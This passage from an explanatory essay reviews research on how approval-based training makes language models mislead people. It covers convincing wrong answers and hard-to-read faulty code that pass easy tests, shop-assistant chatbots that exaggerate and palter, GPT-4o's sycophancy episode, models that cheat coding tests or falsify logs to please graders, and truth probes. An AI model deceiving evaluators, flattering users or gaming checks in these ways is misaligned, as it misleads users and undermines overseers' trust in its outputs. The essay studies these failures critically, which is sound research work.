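The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise means that its wrong answers became more convincing. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. On the programs, they put at least as much effort into judging the trained model's work, spending an average of 558 seconds on each program, compared with 540 seconds for the earlier model's.

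During training, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests, rather than having people rate the programs. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people usually tried a program on two or three simple inputs. People's verdicts correlated more strongly with the reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49), much as the fruit evaluator's verdicts can follow colour more closely than sugar.

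The trained model's programs were also harder to read. In one example, its faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program was also faulty, passing 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

### What happened when the model could read the story

The reading results are weaker evidence than they appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. They asked GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models scored each argument without the story, using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself.

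Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The gain depended on access to the story, since accuracy stayed close to chance when they removed the full story but kept the other changes.

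But even without the story, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline may have depended partly on the older model or on how the researchers prompted it.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argued that many developers have to shorten texts to save computing power, and that real evaluators can't check long articles in the time they have. The second point fairly describes hurried people, but the evaluators in the team's own study had three minutes with the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

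The cuts matter even more for the question of what training does to a model's concepts. A model that hasn't seen the relevant part of a story has no information about the answer to ignore or conceal, so its convincing false answers can't show that training broke a connection between what it had worked out and what it wrote. In the repaired version, the reward model could compare the answer with the story, and training on its scores made the model's answers correct more often. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument depends on approval having this effect, but the result doesn't settle whether the model's states gained the function of tracking the story or of predicting the reward model.

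The critique doesn't overturn all of the original study's findings. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and didn't rerun the human evaluation, so we don't know how convincing people would have found the repaired model's remaining errors. In the programming task, the study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged the model to write dense programs. But the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

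### A shop assistant with the facts in front of it

The chatbots in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did have the relevant facts. Each one played a shop assistant with a table of three products and their features, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. The customer wanted a particular feature but could see only the prices. The researchers varied whether the table listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or had no entry.

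The same team had trained these chatbots for an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The training rewarded conversations that satisfied the customer before she found out whether the product met her needs. A larger language model played the customer and chose between conversations, so the human approval was simulated.

Before training, the chatbot built on Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 87.5% of the cases where it did, 20.9% of those where the table gave no information and 11.8% of those where it didn't. After training, these figures were 97.8%, 84.5% and 67.9%. The three cases were equally common, so the chance that such a claim was true went from

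$$\frac{87.5}{87.5+20.9+11.8}\approx 73\%\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{97.8}{97.8+84.5+67.9}\approx 39\%$$

A customer who ignored the assistant and assumed every product had the feature would have been right a third of the time. Meanwhile, the share of replies with the highest satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

Training might have made the chatbot worse at reading the table, or it might have made its claims depend less on what it had read. To distinguish these, the researchers asked it about the same features in multiple-choice form and took the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They then calculated what they call the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth:

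$$\text{BI}=1-\left|r(p,y)\right|$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to a statement being true, *y* is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false, and *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. Suppose a chatbot gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 that four crates of mangoes are ripe. If it calls the first two ripe and the others unripe, the index is 0.01. If it also calls the third crate ripe, the index rises to 0.35. If it calls the first and last crates ripe and the middle two unripe, its claims don't correlate with its beliefs, and the index is 1. A chatbot that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0.01, because a consistent liar isn't indifferent to the truth.

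After approval training, the index rose by 0.285. The chatbot made more positive claims at every level of belief, with the largest increase for statements it had given a low probability. Liang and colleagues concluded that it had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it.

This is good evidence that the problem was mainly a mismatch between the chatbot's information and its claims. But a multiple-choice answer is also a model output, so the measurement compares two ways of asking the model a question and doesn't examine its internal states. The facts were also entries in a table, and there were no real televisions. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the chatbot's states referred to televisions or just to the table's contents.

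After training, the chatbot's claims were still partly connected to the facts about the product. It claimed a feature much more often when the product had it than when it didn't. On the rarer occasions when it told a customer that a product lacked the feature, it was right 79% of the time, up from 75% before training.

Some of the misleading answers were paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, as when a salesperson praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. Paltering became 57.8% more frequent in the shop, and each instance harmed the customer's purchase nearly twice as much as before. Rewarding accurate sentences is not enough to make a model give people an accurate picture, because an evaluator who checked such answers sentence by sentence would find nothing false.

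The effects were smaller in a test of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, where the four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked rose by about 8–10%. Another language model counted the instances. Its labels mostly matched the majority view of human judges, but those judges often disagreed with one another about what was misleading.

### Approval after the consequences

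The shop gave the chatbot a reason to exaggerate because the customer rated it before she knew whether she had bought the right product. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues compared this with ratings that came afterwards. Let *U*(*s*) be the benefit to a customer if the world is in state *s*. An immediate rating and a rating with hindsight then depend on

$$V_{\text{now}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\left[U(s)\right],\qquad V_{\text{later}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\left[U(s)\right]$$

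The first average uses her beliefs *b* after the conversation, which the chatbot can influence. The second uses a prediction *P* of what she will actually find, made without using the chatbot's claims.

Suppose a crate of ripe mangoes is worth 1 to a buyer and a crate of unripe ones is worth −1, and only 30% of the crates in a shipment are ripe. If the chatbot tells her that a crate is ripe and she becomes 90% sure of it, she expects a benefit of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Once buyers find out what was in the crates, their average benefit is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the chatbot admits that the crate is probably unripe, she doesn't buy it, so her expected and actual benefits are both 0. The false claim therefore gets higher ratings than the admission if buyers rate immediately, but lower ratings if they rate later.

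Waiting for thousands of customers to make bad purchases would be slow and unethical, so the researchers used a language model to simulate what happened after each conversation. Training can still favour the right answer if the simulation is somewhat wrong. If 40% of the simulated crates were ripe, the average benefit of buying would be −0.2, and the admission would still score higher. If 60% were ripe, training would favour the false claim. The chatbot can't improve its score by persuading the customer, because its claims don't change the simulated contents of the crate.

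In the simulated shop, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. Training with hindsight raised both. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, in ten scenarios with prepared replies. The participants rated the chatbot, learned whether any product they had bought met their requirements, and rated it again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
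|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots nearly the same first ratings, although the one trained without hindsight left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The first ratings correlated significantly with the actual benefit only for the chatbot trained with hindsight.

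This contrast fits the idea that approval follows the facts when evaluators learn the facts. But the study made learning them unusually easy, since the researchers told each buyer whether the product had the feature. People who didn't buy anything learned nothing more, so a customer whom the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would not have found out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need to change where the consequences take many steps to appear. For example, it may take years to learn whether career advice was good.

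The benefits of training with hindsight extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a set of tests for invented information, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the version trained with hindsight 0.50. The researchers hadn't trained the hindsight version on those tests, so it seems to have learned something more general than how to describe products.

### Thumbs up in ChatGPT

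A similar problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, four days after it started the release.

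Users could rate a conversation as soon as they read it, but they couldn't yet know whether its advice was good. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The new version had done well in the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results.

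Unlike the laboratory studies, this episode involved real users and a widely used product, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its assessment of their effects was an early one. It published no before-and-after accuracy figures. It also published no measurements of the model's internal states, so we can't tell whether a model that praised a bad business plan had an internal state that represented the plan as bad.

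Chandna and colleagues accept that models trained on users' feedback have misled people. They distinguish this feedback from the judgments of paid evaluators, who follow instructions and have no stake in the advice. An evaluator may give a low rating to flattery that she would enjoy if it were about her.

### Looking for the truth inside the model

If approval training changes what a model says about a fact, its internal record of that fact may survive. Researchers test this with probes, which are simple formulas that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. One common method shows the model many true and false statements, records a long list of activity levels *h* for each, and subtracts one average from the other:

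$$t=\bar{h}_{\text{true}}-\bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

The result *t* is a direction in the space of possible activity. A new statement counts as true if the model's activity lies far enough along this direction.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) built such a probe from the original version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to versions that had been trained further. On six sets of true and false statements, the probe was almost as accurate as one built from the later version itself. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) looked for the same kind of inheritance in attention heads, which a model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text. It scored each head in an original model by its association with truthfulness, then used those scores in descendants of that model that follow instructions or process images.

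These results make it unlikely that later training generally erases the distinction between true and false statements. But they don't isolate the effect of approval training, since developers usually combine it with other kinds.

Whether researchers rebuild the probe after training also matters. Suppose true statements initially produce activity of (2, 0) and false ones (−2, 0), and training changes these to (0, 2) and (0, −2). A new probe would separate them perfectly. The old probe, which uses only the first number, would get 0 for every statement. The model's activity would still contain the information, but any part of the model that relied on the first number would no longer receive it.

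*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reviews evidence of both outcomes. Nabi found that one form of reinforcement learning rotated the direction that probes used, but rebuilt probes remained as accurate. Shi and colleagues found that training on example answers damaged a model's ability to say that it didn't know something, but probes from before this training could still tell the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. *Honesty Is a Race* reports similar evidence after reinforcement learning, in models that had started giving the same verdict every time. In those cases, training mainly damaged how the models used the information.

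Models may represent agreement with a user's mistake differently from other falsehoods. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) studied Llama-3.3-70B with probes for several kinds of truth and honesty. Probes built from any one of five kinds of true and false statement also worked well on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model says something false to agree with the user. The direction for sycophantic lying was considerably closer to the other truth directions in the original models than in the chat versions. Further training therefore seems to have changed how the models organise these concepts internally, particularly for the kind of falsehood that approval tends to reward.

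A probe built from all the kinds together did well on every one, so the truth about those cases was still readable. But it had become harder to find with a probe built without examples of sycophancy. Comparing the original and chat models also can't show which part of the further training caused the change.

Wen and colleagues had less success with their own probe. The method they adapted had detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, with a score of 99.3%, where 50% would be chance. It did little better than chance on the model that had learned, through ordinary reward training, to mislead people. The probe may have missed a state that marked the programs as wrong. But a small model might have learned to pass easy tests without detecting that its programs were faulty, in which case it would have had no such state.

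Probe results also depend on the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared the directions found when a model only read statements with those found when the prompt asked whether the statements were correct. For factual questions, the two directions were almost unrelated in the model's early and middle layers. Probes for arithmetic transferred better. If an instruction alone can change the direction this much, a probe's failure after training doesn't show that the model has lost the information.

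A successful probe may have found something that only correlates with truth, such as what most people believe. A high score therefore doesn't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator unless researchers test the probe on cases where they know the truth and most people don't.

Training can leave information in a model but change when the model uses it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of one model from early and late in its reinforcement learning. The researchers gave copies of the model opposite beliefs about how its work would be graded. Some copies believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the organisation's leaders demanded honesty, and others believed the reverse. The early version broke an explicit promise about equally often in both cases. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed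 the grader rewarded. A second test, which measured how often the model falsified a log, found the same change.

This fits the critics' view that training directs a model towards evaluators' beliefs, at least in its outputs and actions. It doesn't show that the model's concepts have come to refer to those beliefs, because a model that falsifies a log to get a grader's approval may still need an accurate representation of what happened.

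### When a program does the checking

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on automatically checked answers. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the correct answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Accuracy improved, and the models' wrong answers were much less convincing than under the imperfect rewards. In the programming task, evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program worked.

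The reading model's explanations stayed poor, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The reward had depended on which answer the model chose, not on its argument for that answer. Training on checked answers can therefore strengthen whatever states help a model reach the right answer without making it better at explaining why that answer is right.

It can also reward bluffing. Suppose the fruit robot has to call each mango ripe or unripe, and a machine that measures sugar gives it 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the robot is only 50% sure, guessing earns half a point on average, while saying it doesn't know earns nothing. The machine always measures sugar correctly, but the robot still learns not to report its uncertainty. If each wrong answer instead lost a point, a 50% guess would earn 0 on average, the same as saying it doesn't know, and a less certain guess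 would lose points on average.

A model may also pass the check without doing the task. *Honesty Is a Race* describes experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models learned to write code that passed its tests by cheating. A probe built for that kind of task could still distinguish the cheating code from the honest code, while general deception probes did much worse. The models therefore had information that distinguished the two, although both earned the same reward.

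These checks still depend on human judgment. For the reading task, three to five people without a time limit decided which answers were correct. For the programs, people wrote an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program could pass them all and still fail on an input nobody had thought of. The people who set these standards had more time than the evaluators and did their work before training began, so a persuasive answer couldn't influence them. But if they shared a false belief about a story, the check would always count answers that matched it as correct.

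Robots have an advantage here because many of their goals have physical results that a sensor can check, even when a camera shows them badly. A sensor that registered the object's weight could have detected that the hand only seemed to be grasping it, without anyone watching the video. A person could still correct the robot for things nobody had programmed a sensor to detect, such as holding the object too tightly or moving too close to someone.

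Automatic checks work for concepts that someone has defined as a measurement, such as sugar content or the result of a sum. They can't teach a model what makes an explanation helpful or an apology sincere unless a person first decides what to measure. A program could count how often a chatbot says sorry, but training on that count would produce more apologies, not necessarily sincere ones.
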